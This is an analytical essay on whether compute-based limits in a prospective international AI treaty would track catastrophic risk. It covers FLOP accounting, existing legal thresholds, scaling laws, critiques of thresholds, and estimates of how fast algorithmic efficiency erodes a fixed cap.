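# Do the Limits an AI Treaty Can Enforce Track the Risk It Is Meant to Reduce?

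## What a treaty can measure and what makes an AI system dangerous

An AI treaty here means an agreement between states to limit the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. No such treaty is in force. People who propose one want to prevent catastrophes in which a model helps someone make a biological weapon, attacks computer networks on a large scale, or escapes its developer's control. States cannot simply ban dangerous models, because they would disagree about which models were dangerous and inspectors would not know what to look for. They have to limit something they can count, and the usual candidate is the amount of computation used to train a model.

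How much such a treaty would reduce catastrophic risk depends on adoption (which states join), compliance (whether they obey) and effectiveness (the share of the risk that would go away if every state joined and obeyed). These roughly multiply. If states holding 90 percent of the relevant computers join, they obey the rules 90 percent of the time, and the rules remove half the risk where states obey them, the treaty removes about 40 percent of the risk. The question here is effectiveness, and therefore how much of the risk would remain even if every state joined and obeyed.

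### Counting the computation

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with rules for combining them. To train it, a developer feeds it data, compares its output with the right output, and adjusts the parameters so that the next output is slightly better. This takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total is the model's training compute. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures speed. A law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Because the totals are so large, people write them as powers of ten, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25.

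For a standard language model, the total follows from two numbers that the developer chooses before training starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text that the model processes, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. To process one token, the model performs two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations for each. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. For a model that uses all of its 400 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

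An outsider can reach a similar figure from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, the model above would need about 190,000 chip-weeks, or 19,000 chips for ten weeks. In practice it would need a good deal more, since chips never keep up their rated speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run would cost about $70 million and a 10^25 run about $7 million. These estimates assume a rental price they call rather optimistic, and leave out staff and everything beyond the main run.

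### The stages of training, and which of them count

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and picks up facts, grammar and some reasoning on the way. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular kind of task, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the developer's software rewards the good ones. Running the finished model is called inference.

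A single inference uses far less compute than training. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from the example model uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, and matching the training run would take 45 billion such answers. Popular models do produce that many. According to the law-journal article, cumulative inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

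According to the same article, most estimates of a model's training compute cover only the final pretraining run and leave out the test runs before it and the post-training after it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes the questions of which activities to count and how to report them as unresolved.

Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out of the compute count. They argue that the known statistical relationships between compute and performance concern pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total (14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model), and that other firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep re-measuring. These are decent practical reasons, but the same paper cites estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold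 increase in training compute would. On those figures, a treaty limit that excluded post-training would leave out very little compute but miss a large gain in ability. The 1 percent figure is also out of date, because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

### What makes a quantity fit for a treaty

California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, contains a fair description of a usable limit. It requires the state's technology department to review each year which models the law covers. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the answer is simple to work out, and whether someone other than the developer can verify it. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14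 of the Business and Professions Code*.

A treaty has much the same requirements, but they are stricter because its parties are rivals with no common court to settle what a word meant. The parties must be able to define the quantity beforehand, measure it before the dangerous system exists, and check each other's figures. A quantity can meet all these requirements without tracking risk, as the weight of a developer's computers would. A treaty therefore needs a quantity that does both, and four candidates come up most often.

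Compute per training run is practical to limit. A developer can estimate it in advance, and Heim and Koessler point out that companies that rent out computers can verify it without seeing the model's design or its data. They add that it is hard to game because a developer who cuts compute while using the same methods gets a weaker model.

Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them. A limit on chips also indirectly limits compute, since 20,000 A100s at rated speed could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. But inspectors can't tell from the count how the owner uses the chips. The same chips can train one large model, train many small ones, or run copies of an existing model.

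Negotiators could also limit the number of models or developers. To count models, they would have to decide whether a fine-tuned copy is a new one. Under SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, a fine-tuned copy of a covered model would have counted as new if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A limit on the number of models therefore tends to depend on a compute threshold too.

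Of the things a treaty could measure, tested abilities come closest to what people fear. An examiner can test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen or breaks into a practice network. But a model can be tested only once it exists, and by then it may already be the system the treaty was meant to prevent. Heim and Koessler warn that a developer might also be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making it much less capable. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes test results among the things outsiders might one day verify, along with computing resources and the uses of a model, provided they can do so without exposing the developer's secrets.

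### The lines now in law

Laws most commonly use compute to define a "frontier model", meaning one of the most advanced, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models* by the American think tank Third Way. The main thresholds are listed below.

| Law | Threshold in FLOP | What follows above it | Post-training included? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify, test, reduce risks and report incidents | Yes, under Recital 111 | In force since August 2024 |
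| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | No rule given | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Public transparency reports and incident reports, with further duties for large developers | Yes | In effect since 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California | Yes, by the Californian definition | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

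The European figure is a presumption, so a developer whose model exceeds it may still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Under Recital 111, a passage in the law's preamble that guides its interpretation, the compute count includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, which makes it the broadest of the four.

President Biden's order of October 2023 set the first working compute threshold. For models trained mainly on biological data, it used a threshold a thousandth as high as the general one, which implied that the same number of operations can carry very different risks depending on the data. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, and the United States has had no federal compute threshold since.

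The states acted instead, and the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) confirms that SB 53 took effect this year. The statute counts compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the law's 10^26 threshold, though it would fall below it if only pretraining counted. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington research institute, explained that most of the law's duties apply only if the developer also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and reported that outside analysts knew of only a few models above 10^26.

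New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill combined the 10^26 threshold with a second test, more than $100 million in compute costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that, according to KPMG (2026), builds on those of California and New York.

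### From compute to risk

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the harm a model causes, but uses training compute to decide which models the law covers. The harm must be more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The compute threshold is 10^26 operations.

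Heim and Koessler connect training compute to risk through a chain of correlations. More compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk, because a more capable model can be used for more harmful things and people rely on it in more places. Compute is therefore a measurable proxy for risk, which nobody can measure directly, but it is three steps removed from it.

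The first link, from compute to loss, is the firmest. Researchers have found regular curves, called scaling laws, that relate the two. The second link, from loss to capability, is less regular. The law-journal article cites GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is gradual. They may be right, but a dangerous ability could still appear suddenly, because an exploit also either works or fails.

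The last link is the weakest, because much of it depends on factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler list the number of people who want to do harm and their skill, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack. Two identical models trained with the same compute carry different risks if one is kept in a guarded laboratory and the other is free for anyone to download.

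Compute can be a mediocre proxy for risk even if every link in the chain between them is strong. In the simplest case, each quantity depends linearly on the one before it and on nothing further back, so the correlations multiply. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.9, which would be excellent, compute and risk would correlate at 0.73, and compute would account for about half the variation in risk. With links of 0.7, the overall correlation would drop to 0.34, and the share to about 12 percent. These values are made up, and the real relationships are not linear, so the figures only illustrate how quickly a chain like this can weaken.

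### A filter and a cap

A threshold can serve as a filter or a cap. A filter picks out models for closer scrutiny, and their developers must give notice, run tests and report accidents. A cap forbids models above the threshold. All four laws in the table use compute as a filter. Such filters are common in other fields, and Heim and Koessler cite the EU's rule that online platforms with 45 million monthly users must assess the risks they create for society. The user count helps the regulator decide which platforms to examine, without implying that a platform becomes harmful when it gains its 45-millionth user.

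A treaty that bans training runs above a certain size uses the same kind of number for a more consequential purpose, deciding whether a run may go ahead at all. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that compute is unsuited to that decision. They separate three kinds of threshold. A risk threshold sets how much expected harm is too much, as US aviation rules do when they set the acceptable chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold specifies an ability that a model must not have without extra safeguards. A compute threshold is the crudest of the three, and they conclude that because it is "such an imperfect proxy for risk", nobody should use it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

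The argument is strong, but it assumes that models' abilities can be tested. Koessler and colleagues wrote for companies and regulators, who can use compute to flag a model and then test its abilities before deciding what to do. They rely on ability because they concede that estimates of risk are still too unreliable to settle such decisions. Rival states may not be able to run these tests, since each government would have to let the other examine its best models or trust the results the other reported. If states can verify little besides compute, they must choose between a crude cap and no cap. The paper shows that a cap on compute will get some cases wrong, but it does not show that having no cap is better.

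In November 2026 California published recommendations, not yet law, that include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes baseline standards for all AI companies. A limit on an activity is closer to the danger than a limit on computation, but it looks harder to define and to check from abroad.

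### The two errors

A limit can fail by missing dangerous systems below it or by catching harmless ones above it. Critics of SB 1047 said its 10^26 threshold risked both errors. According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) summary of their case, a threshold that nobody could update with other measures might eventually cover routine development while missing smaller models that had gained worrying abilities through more efficient training.

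When they passed SB 53, California legislators knowingly accepted the first error. According to a State Assembly analysis, they narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, partly by excluding foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt) below the compute threshold. The enacted law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may need another law. For now, the state encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold.

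The harm from applying a threshold to a harmless model depends on whether the threshold is a filter or a cap. A filter makes the developer spend some time and money on tests, while a cap prevents the model from being built and forfeits any medicine or science it might have helped with. Heim and Koessler conclude that, other things equal, stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds. This is awkward for a treaty because a ban is the strictest requirement, so their rule would give it the highest threshold and leave the most models below it. Someone who thinks a single missed system could be catastrophic will want a low threshold, even if it forbids a great many harmless models.

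The right compute threshold also changes over time. Better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But as chips get cheaper, smaller and smaller developers exceed it, which Heim and Koessler note is a reason to raise it.

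## The theory: why training compute was expected to track danger, and how a limit on it can fail

The belief that training compute tracks danger comes from the scaling laws that relate compute to loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their pretraining loss. When a model had a sensible size for its compute and enough data, the loss followed a power law:

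loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Each doubling of compute lowers the loss by about 3.4 percent, and each tenfold increase lowers it by about 11 percent, regardless of the starting amount. The trend held across eight orders of magnitude and showed no sign of changing at the upper end.

It has to bend eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor, a part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Their published numbers turned out to be wrong because the fitting software had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and got this instead, where N is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens:

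loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / T^0.3658

In this version of the formula, a developer gets the lowest loss for a given amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Combining it with the rule that training compute is about 6 × N × T gives the following.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.960 | 7.1 |
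| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.912 | 6.8 |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.880 | 6.6 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. These figures are extrapolations, since the largest models used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's errors grow the further it is extrapolated in compute.

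The curve is so flat that going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by only 2.4 percent. This matters for a treaty because a developer who got the same 2.4 percent from cleaner data or a better design would match a 10^25 run with a tenth of the compute. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses the same conversion between loss and compute to measure the harm from training on repeated data, and finds that small gaps in loss correspond to large gaps in compute. Effective compute is a conversion of this kind. It is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, relative to some base year.

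### From loss to a dangerous ability

Developers can forecast their own models' loss well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. OpenAI also used models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, and the forecast was mostly right.

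But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Its method works only where the smaller models solve a problem at least once in a large number of attempts, and the abilities people worry about are likely to be among the hardest. If no small model has ever produced a working exploit, every score is zero and there is no trend to extrapolate. OpenAI also described a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. It concluded that some capabilities "remain hard to predict".

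*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, performance fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better. These results show that a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that an ability will improve smoothly. They don't show what share of dangerous abilities is predictable, because the tasks were mostly ordinary tests of reading and common sense, given to fairly small models.

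More encouragingly, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same pretraining data and equal perplexity tend to have equal abilities, even abilities that nobody could have forecast. Rival states will not train on the same data, so a figure for loss or compute based on one country's models may not apply to another's.

Forecasts of what a model can do also work only over a limited range of compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tried to predict one model's score on one benchmark from models trained with less compute, and the predictions were useful only when those models were within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. Negotiators who wanted to predict what a 10^27 FLOP model could do from experience with 10^24 FLOP models would have to extrapolate across a factor of 1,000.

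### The case for compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler accept most of this, but defend compute as a more practical first filter than risk estimates or ability tests. They add that compute tracks cost. A developer who can pay for a very large run can also pay for safety tests, and a compute threshold doesn't burden startups and universities.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after California's governor questioned such thresholds, focuses on "anticipated" risks, meaning abilities that no model has yet but that one may soon develop. The most capable language models have consistently been those with the most compute, and they arrive in waves of roughly equal ability. Regulators can therefore set a threshold just above the current wave, test every model in the next one, and raise the threshold if they find nothing dangerous. Without a threshold, they would have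 to test every new model, at a cost that might put many small companies out of business, or rely on a measure such as user numbers, which they learn only after release.

This is a good argument for using compute as a filter, which is all its supporters defend. Transformer says outright that compute alone should not decide whether a company may deploy a model. The argument also relies on somebody building the largest models, so that examiners can find a new danger there before it spreads to smaller ones. Under a cap that everyone obeys, nobody builds those models. If the dangerous ability appears later, it will be in a model that the treaty permits, and examiners will not have seen it in a larger one first.

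### Hooker's case against them

In July 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known attack on the idea. Her essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluded that the thresholds then in use were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that it raised real difficulties but lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. Some of the essay's arguments have held up better than others.

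Hooker first points out that some small models outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon with 180 billion, and on one public leaderboard the average top score for models under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about the same as training one with 180 billion parameters on 670 billion tokens, so a small model may still have used a lot of compute. Transformer replies that the best models still come from the largest training runs.

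*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this than either side had in 2024. It uses scores for thousands of openly available models on six benchmarks to estimate a ceiling for each amount of pretraining compute, a score that only 2 percent of post-trained models should beat. The ceiling rose steadily with compute, even though individual pretrained models often did worse than smaller ones. On four of the six benchmarks, a ceiling fitted to one period's models also fit the next period's, with the share of newer models below it within two percentage points of the expected 98 percent. In mathematics, the ceiling for a given amount of compute kept rising over time.

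So compute still matters a great deal, more than Hooker's examples suggest. But the best result obtainable with a given amount of compute improves over time, at least in mathematics, and a cap depends on that result staying fixed. It may be improving on the other benchmarks too. The tests of stability mostly compared one quarter with the next, and if methods improve threefold in a year, the gain in a quarter is only about 1.3-fold, which would be easy to miss.

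Hooker attributes the movement to substitutes for compute. Developers remove duplicates and junk from their data, train small models on the output of large ones (distillation), and find better training methods. A new architecture could make an existing threshold irrelevant. Heim and Koessler answer that such changes should come gradually and that regulators can lower the threshold in response, which the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to do. Hooker's argument has held up well, and the reply is weaker for a treaty than for a law, because rival states would have to agree to each revision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce limits through chips, calls efficiency gains the most widely discussed structural threat to the whole approach.

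Hooker's argument about gains after training has held up best. She pointed out that a developer can make a model much more capable by letting it reason for longer, sample many answers and pick the best, or search for information, and that none of this adds to the training count. Heim and Koessler doubted that such gains would let a model skip whole generations of scaling. They noted that some of these techniques work better on larger models, and suggested that regulators might leave a safety margin of about a factor of ten. Later in 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, which made the question a practical one. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that enough inference could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it, though it doubts that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference.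 Regulators could add inference to the count, as Transformer suggests, but whether a model exceeded the threshold would then depend on how people used it.

Hooker's complaint that no policy explained what to count when measuring FLOP is now partly out of date, because California and the EU have since written post-training into their definitions. Some of the other loopholes Hooker found are harder to close. Under the US executive order, a developer could escape the stricter biological threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. A count for one model is also little help in assessing a system that combines several models and tools, each unremarkable by itself.

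Hooker also argued that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and the work of Lourie and colleagues supports that. This weakens the case for a cap much more than the case for a filter. Regulators will test the models a filter flags, but a cap forbids the training run that would show which abilities appear.

Finally, the essay objected that no government had justified 10^25 or 10^26, and that the American threshold looked "decorative" because no deployed model met it. The second objection is out of date, since a few models had passed 10^26 by late 2025, and Heim and Koessler, as well as Transformer, say that regulators set the line above existing models on purpose. But the numbers still lack a justification. They reflect how much compute the largest models used in 2023 and 2024, and nobody derived them from a level of danger. A treaty that bans everything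 above a number needs some such derivation.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts itself to cover the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers based on Hooker's essay, also recommends moving thresholds. This is sensible for a filter, but a treaty that used such a threshold as a cap would ban the top tenth of models every year, regardless of what they could do. The following year's top tenth would then come from the smaller models that were left.

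### How long a fixed cap holds

The erosion that worried Hooker can be put into a short formula. Suppose a dangerous ability needs an amount D of effective compute, measured at today's efficiency. The treaty caps training runs at C, which is lower than D, and methods improve so that a given amount of compute is worth g times as much each year. After t years a run at the cap is worth C × g^t. Developers who obey the treaty reach the dangerous ability when that equals D:

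t = log(D/C) / log(g)

If D = 10^27 and C = 10^24, the cap is a thousand times lower than the danger level. That would be strict by the standards of 2024, when Heim and Koessler called even a reporting threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 very cautious. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), the cap holds for about 6.3 years. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it holds for 3. If developers can also get the equivalent of ten times more training compute by running the finished model for longer, they need only 10^26 to reach the danger level, and the cap holds for 4.2 years instead of 6.3.

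All of these numbers are illustrative, and D is the most uncertain. The table shows what happens to the same cap if the guess for D is too high or too low by a factor of 100.

| Effective compute the danger needs | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 3 with a tenfold inference gain | Years at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10^27 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 10^29 | 10.5 | 8.4 | 5 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, making the cap ten times lower adds only 2.1 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10. To hold the danger off indefinitely, the parties would have to lower the cap by a factor of g every year. At g = 3, a cap of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years. Twenty-two of Nvidia's A100 chips could perform that many in a week at rated speed, so inspectors would have to look for a small room of computers. Heim and Koessler point out that efficiency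 sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold might have to fall. If defences against misuse improve, the threshold could fall more slowly or even rise.

A cap that fails after six years may still be worth having, because it delays the danger. Suppose that without a treaty the largest run is 10^26 FLOP and grows fourfold a year, the average rate since 2010 according to Heim and Koessler, while efficiency triples each year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year and reaches 10^27 in about 11 months, so the cap delays the danger by 5.4 years. If efficiency grows tenfold a year (g = 10), the delay is 2.4 years. How much risk the delay removes depends on how people use the time. If they do nothing with it, the treaty mostly postpones the risk.

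The formula also uses a single D, although there are several dangers with different requirements. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological models generally need about 100 times less compute than general ones, so a cap chosen with general models in mind could be useless against them from the start. The formula uses a single g too, but Zhang and colleagues found little improvement on some benchmarks and steady improvement in mathematics. The same cap might therefore work for a long time against dangers that depend mainly on knowledge but fail quickly against those that depend on reasoning.

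The formula's smooth growth can also wrongly suggest that there will be warning before the cap fails. Effective compute approaches D gradually, but an ability may appear all at once. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this can happen with abilities on which smaller models all perform the same. Inspectors who tested permitted models every year might therefore see nothing until the year the cap failed. The formula also treats g as independent of the treaty, although the treaty would change it.

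### Displacement

If a treaty limits one input, developers will put more effort into the others. A company that would have used 10^26 FLOP on one training run, but is now limited to 10^24, can use the other 99 percent of that compute elsewhere unless the treaty limits that too. It can run experiments on better methods, generate training data, do more reinforcement learning if the cap doesn't cover it, or give its existing models more time to reason. Its researchers who worked on scaling can also move to other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists inference, distillation, the reuse of existing models and fine-tuning among the substitutes for training compute.

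This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Hooker quotes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hooker illustrates it with Soviet planning, in which factories met quantity targets by making goods so poor that people often threw them away. Capping compute likewise makes it a worse proxy for danger. Before there is a cap, compute varies enormously between developers, and those who spend the most on it tend to have the best data and researchers too, so it is a decent guide to who has the most capable model. Once there is a cap, every ambitious developer trains right up to it. The remaining differences between their models come from inputs that the treaty doesn't measure, so compute can no longer be used to identify the most dangerous one.

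Displacement cancels the benefit of a cap only if substitutes can supply everything the cap took away. In the example, the cap leaves developers a factor of 1,000 short of the dangerous ability. If they can gain that full factor by using the leftover compute in other ways, the treaty changes only their method. If they can gain a factor of 10 before running into diminishing returns, they are still a factor of 100 short and have to wait for better methods, so the treaty's 6.3-year delay shrinks by about two years. Only gains from the extra effort caused by the treaty should count here, because g already includes the improvements to data and methods that developers would make anyway.

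Some apparent substitutes for pretraining are complements, meaning they are worth more to a developer who also has a large pretrained model. A cap on pretraining limits what long reasoning or reinforcement learning can achieve, to the extent that these methods need a strong model to start from.

The kind of danger may also change. A capability gained through training is paid for once and is then cheap to use, while one that depends on extra inference costs money every time. If a model needs 1,000 times the usual inference to do something dangerous, most criminals can't afford to use it that way, and its owner can run far fewer copies. That would help prevent widespread misuse, but it would do much less to stop a government or large company that needs the ability only once, for example to design a single pathogen.

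The treaty could raise or lower g. If a cap makes efficiency the only way to get a better model and g rises from 3 to 4, the cap lasts 5 years instead of 6.3. But researchers learn about methods partly by trying them at large scale, and investors may lose interest in an industry that cannot build bigger models. If g falls to 2 as a result, the same cap lasts 10 years.

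## Statistical studies of how much less compute the same ability needs each year

How long a fixed compute cap stays effective depends heavily on g, the factor by which efficiency grows each year. Researchers estimate g from data on past models. If one model reaches a certain test score with 10^24 FLOP in 2023, and another reaches it with 10^23 in 2025, the compute needed for that score fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

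In practice, two models rarely have the same score, and the newer one usually had more compute as well as better methods. To separate the two causes, a researcher has to estimate how well the older methods would have done with the newer model's compute. Usually nobody has run that experiment, so the estimate comes from a fitted curve.

### The 2024 estimate

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who collected data on more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023. For 231 of these, they had the publication date, parameter count, amount of training data and perplexity on one of three standard text collections. They modified Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling formula so that each model's effective parameters and effective data grow by a constant percentage a year. The fitted formula gives the number of months of progress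 that lower the loss as much as doubling compute would.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for the same ability halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g, the factor by which the compute needed falls each year, about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. People usually round it to 3. The paper tried about 90 versions of the formula. The ten that best predicted the performance of models left out of the fit gave a similar middle value, but together they widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

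The trend, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. The study warns that its data don't directly show even a 10,000-fold gain. It covers only pretraining and can't distinguish better training data from better use of the same data.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a deeper problem. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, but some are ahead, and the quality of their methods probably affects how much compute they use. If so, some gains from skill are wrongly attributed to compute, or the other way round, and the bias could run in either direction. Anson Ho, first author of the criticized study, later called the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepted that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

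### Newer estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability instead of perplexity. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. To find out what compute is worth on this scale, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within a family differ in size but share the same methods and data. The yearly gain is then

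g = exp(b / k)

where k is the rise in ability per unit of log compute and b is the yearly rise in ability at fixed compute. With b at 0.297 and k at 0.168, g comes to about 6.

Because k is in an exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. Using only the Llama 2 models gives fourfold progress a year, using only the Llama 3.1 models gives twentyfold, and the full range is 1 to 50. The result therefore depends mostly on twelve models from one company.

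The same study also estimates progress at fixed compute, which is more directly relevant to a treaty. Ability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and at fixed compute it would have risen by about 0.3. On those numbers, freezing compute would have slowed progress by a little under half. This estimate is also very uncertain. The fixed-compute figure could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, so a freeze might have removed as much as four-fifths of the progress or as little as a tenth.

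A much higher estimate came from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a dozen levels on an index of ten benchmarks, it draws a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median slope is a 16-fold drop in compute a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The author guessed 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

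The slopes for single levels range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that each line is based on few models. In the discussion under the full text of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had set the starting points too high. Excluding both lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median unchanged, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection. Other objections stood. Newer models may be better trained for the tests in particular, and many of them reason at length before answering, so they make up for less training with more inference. One direct comparison supports fast progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute.

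In February 2026 Ho reviewed all of these studies in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. Ho's best guess, counting post-training, was that the compute needed for the same ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times. Ho warned that this guess might change from day to day.

The lowest of the new figures comes from an experiment in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). They took a published training recipe and a public collection of training text for each of several years between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The compute needed for the same ability fell 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Better data contributed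 more than three times as much as better models. Patel and Han think their runs were too small to capture many of the gains that large developers get.

The last column of the table applies the formula for how long a cap holds to each rate, with the cap set at one-thousandth of the danger level.

| Study | Evidence | Yearly gain | Stated range | Years until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small training runs, 2019–2025 methods | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | 15.3 |
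| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 models, 2012–2023, perplexity | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | 7.0 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× | 3.9 |
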